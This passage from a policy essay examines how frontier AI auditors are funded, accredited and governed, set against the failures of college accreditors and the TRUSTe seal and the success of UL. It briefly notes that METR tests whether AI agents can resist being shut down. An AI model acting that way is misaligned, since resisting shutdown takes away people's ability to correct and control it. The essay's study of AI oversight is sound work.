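METR works differently from all these certifiers. Beth Barnes, now its chief executive, founded it in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, according to AI Engineer's *METR*. It examines whether AI agents can, for example, conduct research, carry out cyberattacks or resist being shut down, and publishes its findings. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

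Donations pay for most of METR's work, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Since it sells neither certificates nor insurance, it earns nothing directly from a favourable result.

METR still depends on developers, which give it access to their models and a large supply of free tokens, the units in which they normally charge for use. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An evaluator that caused a developer too much trouble might find it harder to get the next contract. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot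 remove. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount a report, but it doesn't give METR a right to examine any developer.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes audits of frontier developers but does not plan to become a regular auditor. Co-founder Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it will run pilot audits with companies to show what is possible.

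AVERI's funding is more complicated than METR's. Its funders include foundations, individual donors, AIUC, and non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor supplies a majority of the money. Five developers have also offered it free use of their models. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC gave because "they see the value of auditing" for checking compliance with its standards. That motive is believable, but it is also commercial, since more demand for audits would mean more business for AIUC.

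Brundage wants AVERI to take on some of the work of the board that oversees American accounting firms, using "soft pressure" on auditors in place of legal powers. The donation could then become awkward, because AIUC would presumably be among the firms AVERI ought to pressure.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | AIUC | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders or owners** | Various firms, including accountants | Former staff of Anthropic and METR, and an underwriting entrepreneur | Beth Barnes, within a research organisation | Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and others |
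| **Who pays** | Companies seeking certificates | Investors and customers | Donors, plus a small EU contract | Donors, including AIUC |
| **What it examines** | A company's system for managing AI | A particular AI agent | Frontier models and the risks they pose | Pilot audits only |
| **Overseer** | Accreditation bodies | None outside for its accreditation of auditors | None with formal authority | Its own board |
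| **What else depends on a pass** | Repeat business, and often other audits | Sales of insurance | Nothing sold, but future access may depend on good relations | Nothing |

### The developers' own forum

The Frontier Model Forum meets half the definition of a self-created accreditor: frontier AI developers founded it, and its members are the companies that auditors would examine, but it does not approve anyone. Its influence comes from describing its members' practices and presenting them as good ones.

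The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which a developer's own staff assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm or supplement this work "where appropriate". Some caution about outsiders is sensible, since a badly run assessment could leak dangerous information. But the developer apparently decides what is appropriate, so a company with something to hide could use that discretion to limit outside scrutiny.

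In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (September 2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose AI. It cited its own series of reports, including the one on third-party assessments, as a record of the practices that had emerged. The Forum's members know more about testing these models than almost anyone else, but the colleges that helped ACICS design its placement checks were not neutral advisers even though they knew more than outsiders about placing graduates.

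The colleges were advising an accreditor that their own industry dominated, while NIST is a public agency that can ignore the Forum's comments, and an international committee will decide the final text. The Forum's influence would be more worrying if the committee copied the developers' current practices into a standard because nobody else had proposed anything detailed.

Governments have begun to offer an alternative. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. None of them makes money from certificates, but some are eager for their businesses to adopt AI, and the network presents evaluation partly as a way to support that adoption.

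### When auditors write the rules for auditors

The people who examine AI systems are also writing rules for themselves. A group of evaluation organisations set up the AI Evaluator Forum, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, hosted its public launch. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the group planned to release AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at the event. AVERI is a founding member of the forum, and some of its staff helped write AEF-1, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard" that needs a more ambitious and detailed successor.

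Under AEF-1, examiners regulate themselves, and the Forum would fully become a self-created body if it began to approve evaluators against that standard. The danger differs from the one at ACICS. Evaluators who write their own rules may set them low enough to suit themselves, or high enough to keep out competitors, without favouring developers. The rules could still serve developers if they left out whatever developers most dislike, such as an evaluator's right to publish bad results.

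A profession's own rules matter more when official ones are missing. In September 2026, Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, complained in *Schellman CEO* that an accord between the White House and AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires (Desai, 2026). She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of auditors' work. She also doubts that an auditor can be objective about controls it helped design. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so rules like these would probably bring it customers. But they would also bind Schellman, and a bad auditor seems unlikely to benefit from having its work reviewed.

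The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Of its 48 authors, three work for METR, two for Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, two for AIUC, and one each for Transluce and UL Solutions. So at least nine belong to organisations that already examine AI systems or could expect to do so under its proposals. The paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would create work for these organisations. (Authorship does not imply that every author, or any author's employer, agrees with all of it.)

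Some of its other proposals would make life harder for auditors: mandatory disclosure of their financial relationships, waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms, standard contract terms that make auditor shopping harder, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on their clients. An industry group that wanted an easy market would be unlikely to ask for all of these. The authors' interests are therefore a better reason to doubt their estimate of how much auditing the world needs than to doubt their rules for doing it well.

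The paper's plan for accrediting individual auditors deserves more suspicion. Policymakers would create the "auditor of auditors", and government would have the final say over its standards. But the paper leaves the accreditation programme to "the AI evaluation ecosystem", which means largely the auditors themselves. If the evaluators move faster than the government, as they did with AEF-1, they could be accrediting one another before any public body has the power to check them.

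## How laws and agreements give an AI auditor's approval its force

As of early December 2026, Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year. California will approve auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December, but no rule sets the qualifications those auditors must have. These arrangements differ in whether an audit is compulsory, who decides which auditors qualify, and what a developer gains from a favourable audit.

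The college system went wrong partly because the federal government relied on accreditation for 16 years before it had a formal process for judging accreditors.

### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 covers developers that make large general-purpose models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises SB 315's terms. A developer must write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and update it every year. It must also hire a third party each year to audit its compliance, and give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit.

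The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary for the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and the governor has since signed it. In its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's wording, calls the audit mandate the foundation of the whole act.

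The committee's summary mentions no state office that approves auditors, only a requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but auditors of frontier models have only drafts and competing proposals. In a letter opposing a separate bill on auditors, California business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet, called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, and METR's work shows that they exaggerated, but the field did lack settled rules. Illinois has therefore given a good deal of influence to whoever first publishes "best practices" that a court would accept, and that could easily be the auditors or the developers.

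The developer also writes the framework it will be audited against. The law lists the subjects it must cover, but a developer that promises little can earn a clean report by keeping those few promises. ACICS's colleges had a similar advantage when their own representatives set the required job-placement rate at 60 percent. Publishing the frameworks helps, since critics can compare them and point out the weak ones.

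A clean report gives a developer evidence that it has obeyed the law, but apparently no money, licence or protection from lawsuits. A lenient auditor is therefore less valuable to a developer than a lenient accreditor was to a trade school. It still has some value, because a bad report goes to an official who can take the developer to court.

### A promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

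*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. A company first sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. The design, which resembles how large companies handle their accounts, is sensible but incomplete. The reported terms send the auditor's findings to the board, with no provision for publishing them or giving them to the government.

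The accord set no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish its work.

An auditor could start work a month before there is anything definite to audit, because the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor could use that time to learn how the company works, but it could also be drawn into designing the controls and end up judging its own advice. Desai, the auditing executive who complained that the accord does not define independence,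 warns that an evaluator could also accept a narrow scope, report favourably on it and leave customers to take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under examination will write the rules, choose the examiners and receive the reports. Formally, this gives them more control than ACICS's colleges had, because the Department of Education had to recognise ACICS. But the accord gives a favourable report no official effect. That could change, as the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

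### How SB 813 changed in California

California's SB 813 shows how much a bill's treatment of auditors can change before it becomes law. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced the bill in 2025. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), sponsored it. IVOs are AI auditors that a government has designated or licensed.

Under an early version, private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would certify developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm its AI had caused. Companies have little reason to volunteer for an audit that earns them nothing, and the legal defence would give them one. But it would also make the certificate valuable whether or not it made anyone safer. Suppose a developer has a one-in-ten chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit. A certificate that blocked the suit would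 be worth about $10 million to the company, whether the certifier was careless or strict. The person harmed would suffer for the certifier's mistake, much as students did when ACICS approved a bad college.

By June 2026 the bill had a different design. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The commission would have written minimum standards for meeting state law and advanced standards for AI systems that did substantially better. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standards.

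Two of the seven commissioners were to come from businesses that develop or use AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The others were an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the attorney general and the president of the state board that licenses accountants. In July the author agreed to replace the board's president with a practising accountant who had experience of selling assurance on AI. The change received less attention than the AI companies' seats, but it gave a regulator's seat to an auditor on the body that would write auditors' standards. Three of the seven members would then have come from businesses with a direct interest in the result, though the commission would still have been much less dominated by industry than ACICS's council.

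Supporters mostly wanted someone to decide who was competent to audit AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that no reliable standards existed for who could test advanced AI, and that a standing body could update technical rules that would become outdated in a statute. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked that the state would set the goals and independent experts would check the results. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had already recommended a central council on AI. Eticas, a company that audits algorithms and could expect business from the scheme, also supported the bill. Encode, an AI safety group, would support it only if the governor lost some of his power over appointments, and the bill's author agreed to let each house of the Legislature fill one seat.

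TechNet opposed the bill because other states, including Ohio and Connecticut, were writing their own versions, and companies could face conflicting definitions of good practice. The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless it was amended, doubted that seven people could judge audits in fields as different as health care, finance and transport. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The point about expertise is fair, but AI changes quickly for a process that takes years, and companies usually have ample opportunity to take part in such organisations. The Chamber made a stronger point about procedure, which was that the bill did not make clear whether the commission had to publish draft standards for comment or whether a company could challenge them in court.

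The associations had argued against compulsory audits by saying that nobody regulated the auditors, but they then resisted bills that would have begun to regulate them. California legislators had repeatedly tried to require audits, including in an early version of SB 53, the 2025 state law on frontier AI, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. The committee concluded, as the associations had argued, that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit. It is unclear whether the associations would have accepted audits once that framework existed.

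In August the Legislature removed the commission and both kinds of standard from the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the final one 37 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

| | 2025 draft | Mid-2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves auditors** | Attorney general | State agency, using the commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
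| **Who writes the standards for AI systems** | Mainly the private certifiers | The commission | Nobody in government; each IVO proposes its own methods |
| **Industry's formal role** | Could help to create a certifier | Two seats for AI businesses, later a third for an accountant | Engineers from competing AI companies sit on working groups |
| **Effect in a lawsuit** | Protection from some claims | "Relevant", after July's amendments | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim |

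The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them, on grounds that include conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. ACICS, the colleges' own accreditor, also used a working group drawn from the colleges it approved, but it made the final decision itself, whereas in California a public agency will. The law does not limit how many working group members may come from industry.

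Removing the commission also changed who writes the standards. Under the July draft, the state would have written them and the auditors would have applied them. Under the final law, an applicant proposes the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" that it will use, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. College accreditors similarly write their own standards. The agency can reject an applicant with weak methods, but weak methods may be hard to recognise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

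### What a Californian audit is worth

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. Its one legal benefit is for defendants. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The judge or jury may count the audit in the developer's favour and still decide that the developer was careless.

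This probably changes little, because American courts already tend to treat a company's compliance with industry custom as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The wording is odd in two ways. It refers to the fact that an audit was performed, not to its findings, so a developer could mention an audit that went badly, although the injured person would presumably then bring up the findings. It also doesn't require a designated IVO to have done the audit, so designation gives an auditor prestige but no exclusive right to produce the evidence that courts may consider.

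This weak reward has an advantage over the 2025 draft because nobody will pay much for a lenient certificate that a jury can ignore. But it also gives developers little reason to seek a strict one. Insurers or government buyers could give the approval more force. If they began to insist on a report from a designated IVO, developers would need the designation system even though the law makes it voluntary.

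A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who offers, sells or carries out a covered audit in California to be registered with the same agency from 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors will pay an annual fee, supply information about themselves and follow rules on independence. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements, but the state accountancy board must investigate when the agency finds that one has broken the law.

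The registry makes auditors traceable, which matters because a state cannot easily discipline a firm it does not know exists. It does not appear to ensure that auditors are competent, since the digest mentions no test of skill. The law under which expertise is judged is voluntary, and the compulsory one mainly collects information. The Transparency Coalition, which supported SB 813, is therefore too generous when it describes the two laws together as a licensing process for IVOs.

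Registered auditors must display their state registration number on all their advertising to help customers check who they are dealing with, but buyers may mistake the number for a state endorsement. For-profit schools' advertisements once benefited from a similar misunderstanding. SB 813 requires the agency to publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system, but a customer reading an auditor's brochure is unlikely to see it.

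### Virginia and Congress

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of AI auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and recommend a bill that legislators could take up in early 2027. The law does not itself require audits or license auditors, so its effect depends on what the commission proposes.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would both require audits and license auditors. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted documents, staff and records. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive the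 audit results and refer suspected violations to the attorney general, and it could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence.

The draft gives auditors a broader task than Illinois does. An IVO would check both whether a developer had followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was adequate, so it could criticise a company for promising too little. An auditor limited to checking compliance might not be able to do that.

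Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would, in exchange, suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Illinois has the country's only binding audit requirement for frontier developers. If such a suspension covered Illinois and began before the federal centre had licensed anyone, the country would temporarily have no such requirement.

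On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. Its five original cosponsors include Trahan. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for independent audits, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

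Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent. An auditor who arrives months after a decision has to rely on what the company chose to write down. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor as of 17 September.

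None of these American measures would make an auditor's approval a condition of releasing a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a system closer to that in a June essay, which the California committee quotes. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk. Government could then block or reverse a release. An auditor in such a system would be a full gatekeeper, and developers would have a much stronger reason to influence it.

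### Outside assessment in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies cannot lawfully sell some AI products in the EU without outside approval, but these are mostly products that have little to do with frontier AI. Providers of many high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, may assess their own systems. An outside examiner, called a notified body, must assess certain biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied recognised European standards. It must also assess AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. National authorities designate the notified bodies and can withdraw the designation.

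The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards were not ready in time, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay keeps the rules from taking effect before anyone can properly test compliance, but it leaves the public without their protection in the meantime.

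Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not require an independent audit. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the developers' duties, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

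### Where the college pattern returns

| | Is an audit required? | Who decides which auditors qualify? | What does a favourable audit earn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes, every year | No licensing body; the developer hires the auditor | Evidence of compliance |
| **California SB 813 and AB 1405** | No | A state agency, with criteria due by 2028 and a registry by 2029 | Evidence a court may weigh |
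| **Virginia HB 797** | No | Under study | Nothing yet |
| **White House accord** | Promised, but not by law | The developer | A report to its own board |
| **Great American AI Act draft** | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre that licenses auditors | Evidence of compliance |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Yes, depending on the developer's size | National standards, according to the sponsors | Evidence of compliance |
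| **EU AI Act** | For some high-risk products, but not frontier models | National authorities | Access to the EU market |

Illinois and the White House accord most closely repeat the early college pattern, because both bring in auditors before any public body has decided who is fit to audit. California and Virginia avoid this by regulating auditors first, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. The federal draft would solve both problems in a single law if licensing began before the audits were due.

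The gap is less dangerous where approval brings few financial or legal benefits. An unqualified auditor in Illinois may write a useless report, but the report doesn't bring in public money or block lawsuits, and the attorney general can read it and ask questions. The 2025 version of SB 813 was riskier, even though a public official would have designated the certifiers. If that official had chosen badly, people harmed by a certified system could have lost their legal claims.

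Small legal effects can grow, however. Accreditation began in 1952 as a judgement that state agencies could use or ignore, roughly the weight California now gives an audit in court. Federal aid later came to depend on accreditation. The first federal list of accreditors was a copy of an existing directory, used for convenience. If Congress codifies the accord, it may be tempted to list auditors the same way. By then the six companies will have been working with auditors they chose, and those firms will be the easiest to list.

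## Where the comparison with colleges holds and where it fails

The warning that AI auditors could go the way of ACICS can be written out as an argument in six steps:

1. The examined industry shapes its examiners.
2. The examiners' approval brings a valuable benefit.
3. The people whom a wrong approval harms cannot easily judge quality for themselves.
4. Whoever oversees the examiners is weak or arrives late.
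5. Where these four conditions hold together, approvals drift toward leniency.
6. AI auditing is coming to meet the four conditions.

ACICS met all four conditions, but one accreditor cannot show that they generally produce leniency, and AI auditing meets them unevenly.

### How far AI auditing meets the conditions

AI developers influence their examiners more by choosing them and controlling their access than by owning them. In Illinois and under the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the companies still decide what it may see. There is a good reply to concerns about who founded or advised an auditor, since every competent examiner needs the industry's knowledge, and ACCSC challenged Corinthian even though for-profit schools had founded it. But that reply does little to address concerns about hiring and access, because a developer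 can refuse both to an auditor who reports bad news.

The condition that American AI auditing meets least is that approval must bring a benefit. A favourable audit gives a developer little more than some evidence to use in court. But approval can be valuable without any legal reward. In the early years of online shopping, TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and one of its customers credited the seal with an increase in registrations. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. If AI audits helped to prevent regulation, developers would have a strong reason to want audits they could pass.

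The clearest similarity to colleges is that outsiders cannot judge the quality of an AI developer's safety work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how far an auditor has to take the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Customers know much less than these auditors. The comparison is weaker for released models, because anyone can test them, whereas outsiders could not easily inspect Corinthian's placement records. Public testing catches faults that appear in ordinary use, but it does not cover models that a company uses only internally, or the company's defences against theft.

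Oversight of AI auditors is late, but perhaps not too late. California has given its agency about 16 months to publish criteria for AI auditors, whereas the federal government took 16 years to begin formally judging college accreditors. This gives some support to the objection that legislators have learned from earlier failures. But the objection doesn't apply to the auditors promised in the White House accord, because the companies are due to hire them before any American public body has approved an AI auditor.

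### The privacy seal that untrustworthy sites preferred

TRUSTe is a good test of whether the four conditions lead to leniency, because it met all of them. A group of companies founded it in the 1990s because they preferred private certification to the regulation that the FTC was threatening. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year for its seal and mostly vouched for their own practices. Microsoft and eBay were among the companies that displayed the seal.

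Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with TRUSTe's seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software signed up at each website with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with the seal (5.4 percent) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it.

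A seal should reassure a visitor only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But by Edelman's counts, about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. Economists call this adverse selection. A dishonest site has a lot to gain from looking honest, so if the certifier checks little, dishonest sites will be especially keen to apply.

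Complicated sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and the difference shrank but did not disappear when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. A better objection is that TRUSTe's privacy rules did not restrict spyware or the volume of email, so some of the failing sites may have met its standard. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Like NATTS's approval rate, these figures do not measure the quality of the applicants that passed.

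TRUSTe's handling of complaints is more direct evidence of leniency. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years.

The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members also seems to have grown, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged past members by their recent behaviour, so the early years may look cleaner than they were if bad members had since reformed or closed. If the trend is real, it could have happened without TRUSTe lowering its standards, because less trustworthy sites could have applied once the seal had a good reputation.

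In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which paid $200,000. According to the FTC (2015), the company had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out annual recertifications it had promised. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that these were less than 10 percent of all annual reviews and that most of the affected clients were reviewed every other year, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal programme* (2014). The case is good evidence that TRUSTe skipped checks, but not that the unchecked sites were misusing data.

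The FTC also accused TRUSTe of letting websites describe it as a non-profit after it had become a for-profit business. The Los Angeles Times article *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) dates that change to 2008. Edelman's membership data are from 2006, so the seal was doing badly when TRUSTe was still a non-profit.

A rival seal, BBBOnline's, charged websites similar fees but examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample failed, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for uncertified sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter seal also lost the competition for customers. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Approvals across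 a market can therefore become more lenient even if no examiner changes its standards.

### Why the UL mark stayed useful

Manufacturers have long paid for the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) mark, and the mark has still been worth having, so UL looks at first like a counterexample. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, founded the laboratory in 1894 with money from fire insurers. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints a 1912 speech in which the president of the insurers' national board said that the board had paid for UL's buildings and took no rent or dividends, while manufacturers paid for testing their products. According to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, the insurers' direct support ended in 1916, and manufacturers' fees then supported the whole organisation.

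Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, attributes much of UL's reliability to the insurers' continued dependence on its mark. The insurers required approved building materials as a condition of coverage, and when a building burned, they looked for signs that UL had certified a bad product or set a standard too low. An insurer that pays for a fire has a reason to look for the cause and the staff to do so. By contrast, people who received junk mail seldom knew which website had passed on their address. SiteAdvisor could tell only because it used a different address for every site.

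UL's procedures also helped. It charged the same testing fee whether a product passed or failed, moved inspectors between routes in the larger regions, and had outside councils with no commercial interest review its results. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 address in which Merrill reported that UL inspected about 1,000 factories and, in some industries, retested products that had been in use for months or years. He called it a fallacy to judge everything a factory made by testing a sample. UL was also willing to refuse a popular product. Electric irons came on the market in 1912 and often started fires, and Wernick records that UL listed none until 1926.

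UL still earned more from a pass than from a failure. In *Setting Safety Standards*, a study of public and private safety rules, Cheit (1990) notes that manufacturers of approved products also paid for labels and follow-up inspections. But UL had reason to keep inspecting, both for the income and because of the threat of lawsuits over defective products. By the 1980s it inspected each producer at least four times a year, whatever the producer's record. TRUSTe sold many of its certificates on two-year contracts, so skipping the mid-contract review presumably saved it work without losing it a fee.

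Cheit was less impressed by how testing laboratories chose their standards. The laboratories almost never considered whether a product should be on the market, because a ban would have ended the business of testing it. Some staff at the gas industry's laboratory thought unvented space heaters should be banned, but the laboratory went on certifying them. Cheit studied four private standards and judged two reasonable, one too strict and one too lax. He tentatively concluded that private standards were more likely to be too lax than too strict, although Lytton cites the book as showing the opposite.

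UL also made serious mistakes later. The Los Angeles Times' *UL Drawing Fire on Product-Safety Tests* (1999) describes the Omega fire sprinkler. More than 15 years after UL first approved it, the sprinkler turned out to have a 30 percent failure rate. UL had not considered how its parts would react over time with chemicals in the water, and for more than two years UL blamed installers and local water systems. More than 90 percent of UL's revenue then came from companies paying for tests, and many fire-safety officials thought this had made UL less rigorous. Yet even an engineer who had criticised UL for 20 years said its mark probably made products safer.

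UL and TRUSTe both took fees from the companies they examined, and both were non-profits for years, so neither feature explains their different reputations. The best explanation is that insurers, a powerful outside party, lost money from UL's bad approvals and could often trace them. This is not certain, because UL also rechecked more, faced more legal risk and dealt with a more visible danger.

Kosher certification offers some support. Food companies pay the certifiers, and strictly observant buyers watch closely and report mistakes. Lytton found that New York State inspectors visited nearly 900 industrial food plants more than 3,700 times between 2005 and 2010 and recorded four violations of the kosher fraud law. But he chose kosher certification and UL as examples of success, so they can't show how often private certification succeeds.

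UL lacked one of the four conditions, so it isn't really a counterexample. Somebody with a stake in the result could judge its work, and that may have been enough to keep it useful.

### What is different about frontier AI

Some features of frontier AI make lenient audits more likely than lenient accreditation was, and others make them less likely.

| Difference from colleges | Why it could make audits more lenient | Why it could make them stricter |
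|---|---|---|
| **There are few developers** | One client can supply much of an auditor's income | An overseer could re-examine every audit |
| **Auditors need permission for access** | A developer can shut out a critic | A law can require access |
| **Some evaluators live on grants** | They still need access, and grants can end | They lose no fee by reporting bad results |
| **Business customers and insurers use the results** | They may care only about their own losses | They can refuse to buy or insure |
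| **Harm may fall on strangers** | The victims have no contract to cancel | Governments have more reason to intervene |
| **Disasters are rare** | A bad auditor can go unnoticed for years | Ordinary failures still leave evidence |

ITT probably supplied about a fifth of ACICS's fees. If six AI developers divided their work evenly among three auditors, each developer would supply half of its auditor's income from frontier audits. A large accounting firm could more easily afford to lose such a client, unless it also sold the client other services. But a small market makes adverse selection less of a problem. If the law requires every large developer to have an audit, untrustworthy developers can't be the only applicants.

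The most worrying difference is probably that a voluntary evaluator of AI models needs the developer's permission. ACICS could demand a college's records as a condition of approval, but the evaluator can't demand access and may have to ask again for every new model. Grants don't remove the need for permission, and they may create an opposite bias, since an evaluator whose donors fear AI has some reason to find dangers.

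Business customers and insurers are the nearest equivalent to UL's fire insurers. A bank that buys an AI agent can test it, read the audit and choose another supplier, which no student could do halfway through a course at Corinthian. The fire insurers' interests, however, were unusually close to the public's. When a fire spread next door, the neighbour's insurer also had to pay, so the industry bore much of the damage. But insurers of AI products may pay nothing when the harm falls on third parties.

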